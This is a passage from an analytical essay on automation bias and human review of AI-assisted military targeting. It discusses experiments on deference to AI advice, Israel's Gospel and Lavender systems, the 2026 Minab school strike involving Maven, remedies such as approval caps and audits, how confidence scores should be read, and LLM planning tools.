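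Training may explain the gap, but the study can't prove it. The public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, and fewer than half of the cadets invited took part.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of trials, but that figure is probably too high. They say the analysis covers trials in which the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, which should be only about half of the AI-advised trials. But the analysis has 516 trials, nearly as many as the total of about 524 AI-advised trials that 236 cadets would have produced by doing five easy rounds each, with AI advice in four of the nine experimental conditions. Many of the cadets counted as rejecting correct advice had probably already given the right answer and kept it.

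Deference was much stronger in a simulated drone strike. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024), 135 people saw a rapid series of images marked with enemy or civilian symbols. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked enemy or civilian. They gave an answer, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's opinions were random, and it had told participants that it could be wrong and that the decision was theirs.

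When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 percent of the time. Their accuracy in those cases fell from 72.1 percent to 53.8 percent, just above chance. Those who reversed had been less sure of their first answer than those who kept theirs, which suggests that a robot's opinion influences people most when the evidence is poor.

*Black Box Warfare* (2026) found the opposite tendency in a much larger experiment. Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system used in real targeting and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong algorithm aversion, especially when the expected collateral damage was high. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky adds that participants approved strikes more readily when a human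 intelligence officer recommended them than when the program did. This difference disappeared when participants had more detailed information. He found no evidence of automation bias, but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

The Israeli result is evidence against the common assumption that soldiers defer to a machine because it is a machine, but it does not show that they catch the machine's mistakes. For example, someone who approves 80 percent of the strikes an officer recommends and 70 percent of those a program recommends is averse to the program, but may still be approving bad recommendations and rejecting good ones. For the same reason, an explanation that raises approval of AI recommendations is an improvement only if it raises approval of the correct ones.

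What people say about their reliance on AI is weaker evidence than what they do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical military decisions, no participant with a robot adviser reported following it blindly, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." Holbrook's participants might have said the same before the robot changed their minds. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges about their trust in AI, but their answers may not predict what they would do on duty.

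### From the laboratory to a targeting cell

These experiments differ from a targeting cell in ways that could make real approvals either better or worse.

Most of the experiments gave one person a few seconds with an unfamiliar task, whereas a real cell has analysts, lawyers and a target folder, and may have hours to study a building. Holbrook and colleagues' experiment tested memory under uncertainty, and they say it was not meant to model military target identification. The 58 percent figure should therefore not be read as a forecast of how often officers would give in.

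Other differences suggest that the laboratory results understate the problem. The AI's advice to the cadets was wrong half the time, and they had only ten aircraft to identify. An officer whose software has been right 200 times in a row has much less reason to check the next recommendation carefully. Kahn and colleagues cite an earlier review that found people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. A more accurate program can therefore make fewer errors while its users catch a smaller share of them.

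The experiment with the cadets also tested only one of the two forms of automation bias, accepting wrong advice. It did not test whether people noticed something the system had failed to flag, such as a school missing from the no-strike list.

It also could not measure the effect of orders. If a headquarters instructs its officers to treat the program's output as sufficient, an officer who approves in seconds may just be obeying. Kahn and colleagues attribute bad results in that case to the senior people who wrote the procedure. An inquiry would be wrong to blame the officer for automation bias.

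### A thousand targets in a day

War on the Rocks repeats the widely cited figure of a thousand American strikes in 24 hours during the 2026 war with Iran and calculates that this leaves about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumption that one person approves every target, one after another, on the day of the strike.

| Assumption | Decisions in 24 hours | Approvers on duty | Time for each decision |
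|---|---|---|---|
| One person approves every target in sequence | 1,000 | 1 | 1.44 minutes |
| Ten people work in parallel | 1,000 | 10 | 14.4 minutes |
| Two of the ten must approve each target | 2,000 | 10 | 7.2 minutes |
| Commanders approved 700 targets earlier | 300 | 10 | 48 minutes |
| As above, and approvers refuse two candidates for each one they accept | 900 | 10 | 16 minutes |

A strike rate can overstate or understate how often people decide whether to approve a target. In deliberate targeting, staff may have validated a target weeks before the war, and a commander may have approved it as part of a list. An air force can also strike one approved target several times. But the strike count omits candidates that someone examined and refused, and someone still has to check that a building approved weeks ago hasn't changed.

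Approvers who can handle the average load can also fall behind at busy times. If ten approvers spend ten minutes on each request, they can clear 60 an hour, well above the average of 42 an hour when a thousand arrive each day. But if 120 requests arrive together after an enemy barrage, the last one waits almost two hours. The pressure to skim is strongest during such a surge, which a daily total would not show.

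Keeping ten approvers on duty around the clock takes 30 people working eight-hour shifts, not counting cover for days off. The entire targeting cell in the Maven exercises had about 20 people. A large military can provide 30 trained officers, so a force that allows 86 seconds per decision has chosen to staff approvals that way.

### Gospel and Lavender

The best-known allegation of rubber-stamping concerns the Israeli military in Gaza, which has used two systems. Gospel recommends buildings and other structures, and an analyst decides whether to pass each recommendation on. Lavender lists people. Six unnamed intelligence officers whom Yuval Abraham interviewed for +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call, said it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

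The Guardian, which received the officers' testimony, quoted one who spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. This officer said they contributed nothing "apart from being a stamp of approval". According to +972, officers often checked only that the target was male. Because Lavender listed men, this check could catch cases where the military had located a woman by mistake, but it could not distinguish a fighter from a civilian man with a similar name or habits.

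The officers also said that the military approved Lavender for wide use after checking a sample and finding it about 90 percent accurate. If that rate held for all 37,000 names, about 3,700 were wrong. The public record doesn't show how many people on the list the military attacked, who checked the sample, or what they counted as a correct answer, so this figure is not an estimate of how many people Israel killed by mistake.

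The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) called some of the claims baseless. They described Lavender as a database and denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. They said their directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* also says that military lawyers must sign off on every target, even if there are hundreds in a day. That makes a purely automatic process unlikely, but a lawyer with hundreds of files has little time for each one, as any other approver would.

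Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the Washington Post, think early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide on a strike were probably wrong. They attribute how the military used Lavender to the confidence levels its commanders accepted. If they are right, the most important approval came when someone senior accepted a 10 percent error rate for attacks on people, which left the officers at the screens little to decide.

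The two accounts may overlap. An officer could have spent 20 seconds on a target after other staff had examined it at length, or some units could have ignored a directive that others followed. The directives and a log of approval times would largely settle this, but neither is public. The Cove's essay argues that Israel has a problem either way, because its process was either inadequate or too poorly documented to survive independent review.

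Israel's reported strike rate did not require officers to approve targets in 20 seconds. In December 2023 the military said it was striking as many as 250 targets a day. At that rate, even one approver working around the clock would have had almost six minutes for each. If officers did spend only 20 seconds, the more likely reasons are too few staff, many more targets to review than were struck, or a belief that longer checks were pointless. The Guardian's sources also described pressure to produce more targets.

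Gospel mainly increased the number of targets. Aviv Kohavi, who led the IDF until 2023, said that it produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, half of which the military attacked, whereas the military had previously produced about 50 a year. A review of that war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that analysts had discarded the intelligence on sites they judged not to be targets, so Gospel had few examples of what not to attack. An analyst who refused a target was making a real decision, but that decision did not affect how Gospel assessed the next similar building. The institute's vice president hoped that Israel had since fixed this.

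Shereshevsky thinks the scale of targeting is the deeper risk. The law of war permits attacks on military targets but does not require them, and armed forces have often attacked fewer targets because they lacked the time or staff to find more. A program that produces fifty lawful targets a day removes that limit. Carefully approving each one would prevent mistakes but not necessarily reduce the destruction.

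### Human error and the cost of waiting

People also choose the wrong targets without AI, as they did in Kunduz and Kabul. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes a mistake he made as a US Army Ranger platoon leader in Afghanistan in 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Radio intercepts indicated the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong place and wounded two Rangers.

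Ramos had the authority to refuse, years of training and what looked like three sources of evidence. But his snipers and machine-gunners were exhausted, were watching the same ridge and expected an enemy. He thinks software that flagged contradictions in the data might have changed the outcome, though he opposes letting a machine make the decision.

Rejecting a machine's assessment can also kill people. In 1988, the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, believed otherwise.

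Waiting can also lead to deaths. If an officer spends ten more minutes checking a truck that is carrying rockets, the truck may fire them at the port. Those deaths are less likely to lead to an inquiry into the approver, because people blame harmful inaction less than harmful action, according to research cited by Kahn and colleagues. A system that counts only wrongful strikes would therefore push officers to refuse too many strikes, just as counting only approvals pushes them to approve too many.

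Speed can improve decisions if the force spends the time it saves on difficult cases. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the hope that software will take over technical details so that people can concentrate on matters such as compliance with the law. War on the Rocks goes further and suggests using a second AI to argue against each recommendation. Both ideas are plausible. A program that matches coordinates in a second could free an analyst to spend an hour checking whether families have moved into a warehouse. But Kohavi's figures suggest that Israel used much of the time it saved to produce more targets, and the Army leaders who want a thousand decisions an hour from Maven seem to intend the same.

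### Which remedies would help?

A cap on approvals is the easiest remedy to enforce. It would stop one tired officer from approving sixty targets in a row. With a limit of six an hour per officer, ten officers could still approve 1,440 in a day, enough for a very intense air campaign. But an officer could wait nine minutes and then approve a target without looking, and a cap could delay an urgent defensive strike. A cap suits planned targets best, with a named senior officer able to lift it in an emergency.

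Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany have considered limiting the harm rather than the pace. Strikes that rely on decision support would be presumed unlawful above a fixed level of civilian harm, or allowed only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky admits that "high-value" is hard to define and that the rule might encourage an enemy to hide among civilians.

Requiring a second approver adds little protection unless that person can see different evidence. Suppose the first officer misses 30 of every 100 wrong recommendations. A second officer with separate evidence and the same skill would miss about 9 of those 30. A second officer who reads the same screen and accepts 80 percent of what the first one missed would let 24 wrong strikes go ahead, for twice the labour of a single approval. The Cove's version would require a second authority only above a set risk, such as a high estimate of civilian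 harm or a recommendation from an ally's system, and would limit the delay. That is a sensible way to use scarce staff, provided the rule also specifies what new evidence the second officer must examine.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists several civilian remedies, including asking people for an independent judgment before they see the machine's answer. Colonel Marsh's officer, for example, would look at the image and type "lorry, load unclear" before the words "rocket truck" appeared. But Holbrook's participants also answered first, and they changed most of their answers when the robot disagreed. The first judgment is therefore more useful for triggering a further check than for settling the decision. If it conflicts with the program's answer, the procedure should require a check by another sensor or analyst, instead of asking the same officer to choose again.

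Some checks should happen before a recommendation reaches the approver. *Applying precautions in target verification with AI decision support systems* argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, and that some necessary precautions lie outside the human operator's role. For instance, software could withhold any target that overlaps an entry on the no-strike list. This would help the approver most when time is shortest, though it depends on the list being accurate.

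*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends requiring a written reason for approving as well as for refusing, and auditing a sample of approvals. Requiring a reason for both removes the extra work that discourages refusal. The audit can find approvals given without thought. A low refusal rate proves little by itself, because analysts earlier in the process may already have removed the bad targets.

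A force could test whether officers catch bad recommendations by mixing some known to be wrong into the queue during exercises, much as airport security staff are tested with images of weapons that aren't in the bag. If officers approve targets wrongly identified as rocket trucks as readily as real ones, the commander learns before an operation that the approval step is not protecting people from mistaken strikes.

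## What failed in the strike on the Minab school?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. More than 150 people died, most of them children. US military records still listed the building as a military facility. American doctrine gives analysts, lawyers and commanders a role in reviewing each target, but none of them stopped the strike.

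Reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported 157 dead, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Amnesty International gives 156, including 120 children. Earlier figures were higher. The UN human rights chief cited a reported 168 in March (OHCHR, *UN High Commissioner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026), and Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 had died, as Human Rights Watch noted. Several of these totals come from Iranian officials, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if the sources were independent. The research group Airwars has published the victims' names and ages, and its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* puts the number of schoolchildren killed above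 100.

### An unpublished investigation

The Pentagon opened a formal investigation in March after a preliminary assessment found the United States at fault, according to an unnamed official cited in *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026). The Pentagon has not released the findings. The fullest account of the causes is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, which includes Bloomberg's interviews with officials directly involved in the investigation. Those officials said in September that the report had been nearly complete for several months.

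On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth when the report would be released. Two days later, according to EconoTimes, Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. No report seems to have appeared since the elections.

The account of the causes depends on anonymous officials describing a document that outsiders can't read. The officials said there were limits on what they could share, and some may have wanted to shift blame from their own offices. Commercial satellite images support their account of the building's history, but outsiders can't check what they said about the use of Maven or the planning timetable.

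### How a school became a target

The school building once belonged to a naval compound of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty's analysis of satellite images, cited in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026), shows that a dividing wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The Los Angeles Times describes walls and entrances that separated the school from the base, apparently complete by 2017. An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a soccer pitch and play markings on the ground.

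In 2019 an American intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site and recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main military intelligence database, which is used in targeting. The database continued to list the building as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming air assault that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond. The Guard's naval division was high on Central Command's target list. According to a New York Times report cited by Human Rights Watch, Central Command officers created the coordinates for the strike from outdated data supplied by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA).

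Staff entered the site into Maven along with other potential targets, and it was among the targets recommended for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in past conflicts, but with Maven, staff did much of the work in several minutes. No one corrected the site's old classification during the later stages of review.

The missiles did not stray into the school. Amnesty found that precision-guided weapons hit it directly, in an attack that also struck 12 structures in the compound next door. Orenstein (2026), in a legal analysis for Just Security, counts three missiles that hit the compound, while officials cited by Bloomberg and the UN mission count two that hit the school. He puts the number of pupils present at 170 to 264.

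The UN mission gives a different reason for the attack. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not verified it properly. Both explanations could be true, since a report of a commander would seem more believable if the database already listed the building as military. But they point to different missing checks. An analyst could have noticed that the classification was outdated by looking at recent images. Verifying the report would have required evidence that the commander was there. Even if he was, the planners would still have had to weigh his death against those of the children around him, which they could not have done without knowing that the building was a school.

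Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads Central Command, told Congress in May that the investigation was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base (Stewart and Zengerle, 2026). Even if the base next door was a lawful target, that did not make the school one. According to Just Security's analysis, the building lost its military status once it became a school walled off from the base, no matter how confident the DIA was in its classification.

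### The outdated record

The outdated record is the best-supported of the suspected causes, because anyone can compare the satellite images with how the military treated the building. The record had been wrong for about nine years.

The 2019 note suggests that the military had more trouble correcting its records than noticing the change. The public account mentions only "modifications", so the analyst may not have realised that the building was now a school. But if a remark about new walls had reached a targeting officer, it would have given the officer a reason to look again.

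Wider access to the no-strike database could have saved the hospital in Kunduz, but at Minab it would only have shown more people the wrong classification. Vetting by the wider intelligence community might have helped, although a building long listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility would have been unlikely to stand out as a doubtful case.

### The rush to finalise targets

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Officials told Bloomberg that the order for such a large assault left less time to finalise targets. This may explain why nobody did a final check on the school, but not why the record had been wrong since about 2017.

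A final check of each target's file against recent images would not have taken long. If each check took an analyst half an hour, a thousand targets would take 500 hours, which 50 analysts could finish in ten. A commander who could not spare 50 analysts could have had the buildings with files several years old checked first, or left those buildings for the second day. Planners wanted to hit Iran before it could respond, so delaying the whole assault would have given up some military advantage, but delaying the strike on one building at a naval compound would have given up much less.

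Maven had also cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. Staff could have used some of the time saved to check old files, but the order for a larger and faster assault gave them a reason to use it on more targets.

### What staff expected from Maven

The officials said some Central Command personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence on a target. It is not clear why they expected this.

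Palantir denied responsibility for the data in Maven and for "identifying intelligence deficiencies", and said nothing showed that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its Pentagon contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. But they added that people who use tools like Maven often come to understand them differently from the contract's terms.

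The officials and the company could both be right. Maven may have worked as the contract required while its users believed that it also checked for old intelligence. In that case, an analyst who saw no warning would have assumed that the intelligence was current. This would be the less-studied form of automation bias, in which people miss problems that a system fails to flag. Whoever trained the staff and decided what the screen displayed would be mainly responsible for preventing it. Palantir employees work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, so staff there who wondered what Maven checked could probably have asked them.

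The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the outdated record. "Relied too much" is the judgment of unnamed officials, and no public log shows what the staff saw or how long they looked at it.

An automatic check might not have found the 2019 note. Maven combines more than 150 data inputs, but software can compare only the sources it receives, and the note was in a system that was not connected to the main database. Recent satellite images would have offered a better chance of catching the error.

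### The missing civilian-harm review

After the Kabul strike in 2021, the Biden administration built up civilian harm mitigation teams, which map where civilians are, assess whether they are likely to be present and propose lower-risk ways to attack. Hegseth later dismantled most of these teams. People with direct knowledge told Bloomberg that he cut several teams by about 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people in total, and Central Command's team from ten people to one.

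No member of a civilian-harm team reviewed the school site before the strike. Such reviews were never mandatory but had become routine. The officials blamed both the cuts and a decision not to involve the team in planning and operations. Even without the cuts, the full team of ten would not have reviewed the site if commanders had left them out.

The one person who remained could not have examined every target on the first-day list. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take that person 500 hours, or more than twelve 40-hour weeks. Ten people would need 50 hours each, so even the old team would have had to start early or choose which targets to examine.

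According to the Los Angeles Times, it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school. A reviewer who looked at recent images would have had a good chance of raising them, since the playground was visible and the school operated openly. But the reviewer might have skipped this target if they had used the military database to decide which targets were near civilians.

### Who has answered for it?

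The available accounts do not identify who nominated, validated or approved the building as a target. Under American doctrine, the joint force commander approves the target list. This suggests, but does not establish, that Cooper or someone to whom he delegated that authority approved the school as a target.

| Person or body | Part in the events | Public answer |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence analyst | Noticed changes in 2019 and recorded them in a separate system | Not publicly named |
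| Defense Intelligence Agency | Supplied the outdated data | The Pentagon has published no findings about its part |
| Central Command's targeting staff | Created the coordinates and used Maven | Not publicly named |
| Admiral Cooper | Led the command that carried out the attack and ordered the investigation | Promised Congress transparency |
| Defense Secretary Hegseth | Cut the civilian-harm teams | His department says the investigation continues |
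| President Trump | His administration demanded the rapid assault | First suggested Iran was to blame, later said "nobody" hit the school on purpose |
| Palantir | Supplied Maven | Denies responsibility for the data |

The analyst who noticed and recorded the changes is the easiest person to blame unfairly, because entering such notes into the main database may have been someone else's duty, or nobody's. The DIA supplied the data, but the public accounts do not establish who should have corrected the entry. In the earlier flour warehouse example, each office could similarly say that it had relied on another.

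A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit. On 10 March a White House spokesperson said the Pentagon would release a full report, according to Amnesty International USA. Lawmakers later demanded the findings again (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and in July Trump told Fox News that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what happened.

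After the Kabul strike, by comparison, the Pentagon admitted its mistake in less than three weeks. About six weeks later, the Air Force inspector general presented his findings, which gave the public an official explanation to examine.

The Pentagon gave the Minab investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which should have made it more independent. But lawmakers say the general submitted a first version in April and Central Command has held it since, according to Egypt Independent. If so, the command under investigation has a say in when the findings come out.

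### The UN mission's finding

In September the UN mission reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed a war crime at Minab. SABC News' *US may have committed 'war crimes' in Iran* explains that the phrase means the evidence gives the allegation a credible basis and warrants further investigation. A criminal conviction requires a higher standard of proof. The mission's members are independent experts, not judges, and Hindustan Times notes that their 18-page report is not binding. The report also accused Iran's government of crimes against humanity in its crackdown on protesters.

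The mission called the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the failure to update the intelligence and verify the target was worse than negligence. It said the United States acted "while being aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object".

Press accounts differ on which crime the UN fact-finding mission found. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026), reprinted from UN News, describes the crime as launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes quotes the mission as naming the crime of attacking a civilian object. The second fits the known facts better because the missiles hit the building planners had chosen.

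Either way, the mission relies on recklessness, which was enough for the Yugoslav tribunal but normally is not enough under the Rome Statute. Iran has not ratified the Statute, so the International Criminal Court could act only if Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the Security Council referred the case. The United States could veto a referral.

A prosecutor would also need to show that a particular person was aware of the risk, because the US itself cannot stand trial. An analyst's note from 2019 does not show what a commander knew in 2026. The best evidence would be a warning to someone senior that many target files were out of date, followed by an order to strike without updating them, but no such warning is public. With this evidence, the case would resemble that of the commander who approved strikes on forty warehouses after reading that one in five was civilian.

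The case against the state is easier to make. Human Rights Watch argued in March that the strike "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military had clearly not taken all feasible precautions. That argument is strong if the building, a fixed target, was recognizable as a school in commercial images.

The United States says that it does not target civilians and that its operations follow the law of armed conflict. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report. The mission found that the United States knowingly took a risk, and denying that anyone meant to hit a school doesn't answer that finding.

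### How much of this was AI?

According to Amnesty International, Cooper confirmed in March that American forces were using advanced AI tools to process large amounts of data for their operations. The claim that Maven recommended the school comes from the unnamed officials. In their account, the software ranked a site that people had already classified wrongly, and did not discover the building or misidentify a playground as a barracks.

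The same kind of mistake has happened without modern AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. By the American account, planners had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old address. An intelligence officer had doubts about the target, but the attack went ahead. China rejected the explanation that the bombing was an accident.

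Maven could still have made the Minab error more likely to get through, by speeding up the work and by giving staff false confidence that it checked for old data. One case cannot show how large that effect was. That would require knowing how many of the 1,000 targets had outdated files, how many of those files staff or software caught, and how a slower process would have done with the same list. The process may have been more accurate than those of earlier wars if the school was one of two such errors, but it was dangerously bad if the school was one of fifty.

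The retired general David Petraeus said in October that he believed a human made the final decision. His assessment agrees with Bloomberg's account, in which Maven informed a human process but did not order the attack. The strike is therefore evidence that human approval is not sufficient protection. Because Maven falls outside the senior review in Directive 3000.09, a force could follow that directive fully and still make this mistake.

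### What changed afterwards

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. Central Command has added more open-source information about civilian activity and strengthened its procedures for updating planned targets before a strike. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg the new software had already caught some anomalies.

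These changes address the outdated record directly and add roughly the check that some staff had wrongly assumed already existed. How much they help depends on how many bad files the software misses, and neither Palantir nor the Pentagon seems to have published that figure.

Suppose ten of 1,000 planned targets have outdated files. If analysts catch half of them, five remain. Adding software that independently catches 80 percent would leave one. If the analysts then became less careful and caught only a tenth, about two would remain, still fewer than the five missed without software. But the two checks may not be independent. If the newest image of a building is six years old, the software and the analyst will probably both miss a school that opened last year.

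The reported changes do not include rebuilding the civilian-harm teams. Maven also cannot correct the military's authoritative databases by itself. If it flags a school that a database lists as a barracks, someone has to change the entry, or the building can appear on the next target list.

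## How can AI recommendations be kept open to a commander's scrutiny?

Some of the staff who prepared the Minab strike reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence, so the absence of a warning may have reassured them. A screen can mislead people in this way even if everything on it is true, because doubts tend to get lost as a recommendation moves up through a staff.

Suppose an analyst has two reasons to think a warehouse on the edge of town holds rockets: a satellite image from last week showing lorries outside, and an informant's report from eight months ago. She also knows that a flour company once leased the building, so she writes "probably rocket storage". Her section chief has sixty files to summarise and shortens this to "assessed rocket storage". The targeting software files the building under "rocket store" because the form has no field for "probably". The commander sees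 line 14 of a ranked list: rocket store, confidence 0.94, expected civilian harm low. Each step saved time and nobody lied, but the commander can't ask about the old report because nothing on the screen shows that it exists.

Language models can add to the problem when they summarise. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tests how well they analyse a military mission and, among other mistakes, penalises treating a moderate-confidence attribution as confirmed fact. Older methods lose information too. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe air planners who store their target lists in spreadsheets and slides, which different headquarters struggle to keep consistent. A single shared file could let the commander open the analyst's original note, if the software keeps the note attached to the target.

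### What should travel with a recommendation

| Item | Invented entry for the warehouse | What the commander can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Source and age of data | Image, 6 days old; informant, 8 months old; database entry, last checked 6 years ago | Order a new image before approving |
| Model version | Building detector 7.2, installed on Tuesday, tested on rural sites | Ask whether anyone has tested it in towns |
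| Confidence and its meaning | 0.94 that the building is used for storage; no estimate for rockets or for people inside | Ask what supports the word "rocket" |
| Contrary evidence | Former flour store; no guards visible | Weigh it, or send someone to check it |
| Rejected options | Hitting the trucks on the road; no drone available after dark | Find a drone |
| Checks so far | Analyst checked the image; lawyer read the file; nobody has rechecked the informant | See which check is missing |

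The last row would replace the word "validated", which doesn't show the commander who looked at what. It would also help prevent each office from assuming that another has compared the database with the images.

The model version matters because developers may revise the software every few weeks, and because a detector that works in one place can fail in another. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco give the example of a program trained to find tanks in European or winter images but used in a desert. They also say that armed forces generally don't yet have tools that detect such failures automatically and warn the operator. Until they do, a person has to compare the test conditions with those in the field.

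A commander with hundreds of targets can't read six entries for each. The list could show only the exceptions, such as an essential source more than a year old, any contrary evidence or a missing check, and keep the rest one click away. The force should set the rules for exceptions in advance, so that the software that ranks the targets doesn't also determine which exceptions the commander sees.

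### What 94 percent means

Suppose a detector flags 94 of every 100 rocket trucks and correctly ignores 94 of every 100 other vehicles. The share of its alerts that are correct depends on how many of the vehicles are rocket trucks, but a commander could easily assume that it is 94 percent.

| For every 1,000 vehicles | 5 percent are rocket trucks | 50 percent are rocket trucks |
|---|---|---|
| Rocket trucks | 50 | 500 |
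| Other vehicles | 950 | 500 |
| Correct alerts | 0.94 × 50 = 47 | 0.94 × 500 = 470 |
| False alerts | 0.06 × 950 = 57 | 0.06 × 500 = 30 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 47 ÷ 104 = 45 percent | 470 ÷ 500 = 94 percent |

If *p* is the share of vehicles that are rocket trucks, the share of alerts that are correct is 0.94*p* ÷ (0.94*p* + 0.06(1 − *p*)). If 5 percent of vehicles are rocket trucks, an officer who approved every alert would attack more ordinary vehicles than rocket trucks, even though the detector is 94 percent accurate.

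In a war nobody knows *p* exactly, and the share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on it. If *p* is 2 percent, 24 percent of alerts are correct, and if it is 10 percent, 64 percent are. *p* can also change during an operation. If the enemy withdraws most of its rocket trucks at noon, the alerts become much less reliable that afternoon, although the software is the same.

Earlier checking raises the share of alerts that are correct. The Australian commander at 02:47 also saw a confidence of 0.94, but for one of seven targets that analysts had already selected. Probably far more than 5 percent of those targets were real. A second sensor helps for the same reason. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent, about 93 percent of the alerts that both sensors agree on will be correct, even where only 5 percent of vehicles are rocket trucks.

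The score beside a single target also differs from the detector's overall accuracy. A score of 0.94 is useful only if the force has checked that, in similar conditions, about 94 percent of targets with that score are real. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that such scores are often "dubious", because a program can report a wrong classification with high confidence. A commander would learn more from a count of past results, for example that people checked 40 similar alerts in this valley this month and found 18 rocket trucks. The commander could also see how limited the evidence is, since with 40 cases the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 60 percent.

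### Correct data on the *Vincennes*

A frightened or tired person can misread good data. In 1988, the cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an Iranian airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's military also used. The ship's Aegis system recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported a fighter descending towards them. The captain fired about seven minutes after takeoff and shot down the airliner.

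The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had probably distorted how the crew read the data. The display made the data easier to misread because the large screens showed where the aircraft was, but its altitude appeared as a number on a small separate readout, so an operator had to compare several readings to tell whether it was climbing. Admiral William Crowe, then Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the investigation and recommended looking at displays that would mark a contact as ascending or descending.

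A targeting screen can repeat this mistake by showing the age of a file in small type in one corner while the words "rocket store" fill the middle. Labeling the target "Rocket store, last confirmed six years ago" would put the reason for doubt where the commander is already looking. But even with a better label, the crew would still have faced the gunboats and been afraid. It might have helped more to have a second person read the altitude aloud without first hearing that a fighter was attacking.

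### When AI drafts the plan

Staffs also use AI to plan. A commander normally chooses among several courses of action, which are candidate plans that set out which forces do what, where and when. *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025) describes COA-GPT, an experimental system that takes a commander's mission information as text or images and returns courses of action within seconds. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) reports that other researchers have proposed AI-enabled wargames to evaluate the options. If similar models draft the plans and score them, an option that the drafting model leaves out may never reach the wargame.

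The commander can judge only the options on the screen, a problem War on the Rocks calls the "triage trap". Suppose the enemy is about to fire rockets at a port, and the software offers three plans: strike the warehouse, strike the trucks or destroy a bridge. All three are attacks, perhaps because most of the data describes targets. Moving the ships away for two days might work better, but it isn't on the list, so a commander could weigh the three plans carefully and still make a bad choice.

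*MA-Bench* gives some evidence of how much a model can leave out. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which a staff defines the problem before anyone drafts a course of action. Experts wrote ten fictional crises, each with ten to twelve documents, and 1,257 requirements that a good set of briefs should meet. The best model, Muse Spark 1.3, met 62 percent of them. Across the sixteen models in the main comparison, briefs met 58 percent of the requirements whose answer was stated in a single document, but only 33 percent of those that needed an inference. About six in ten failures were omissions.

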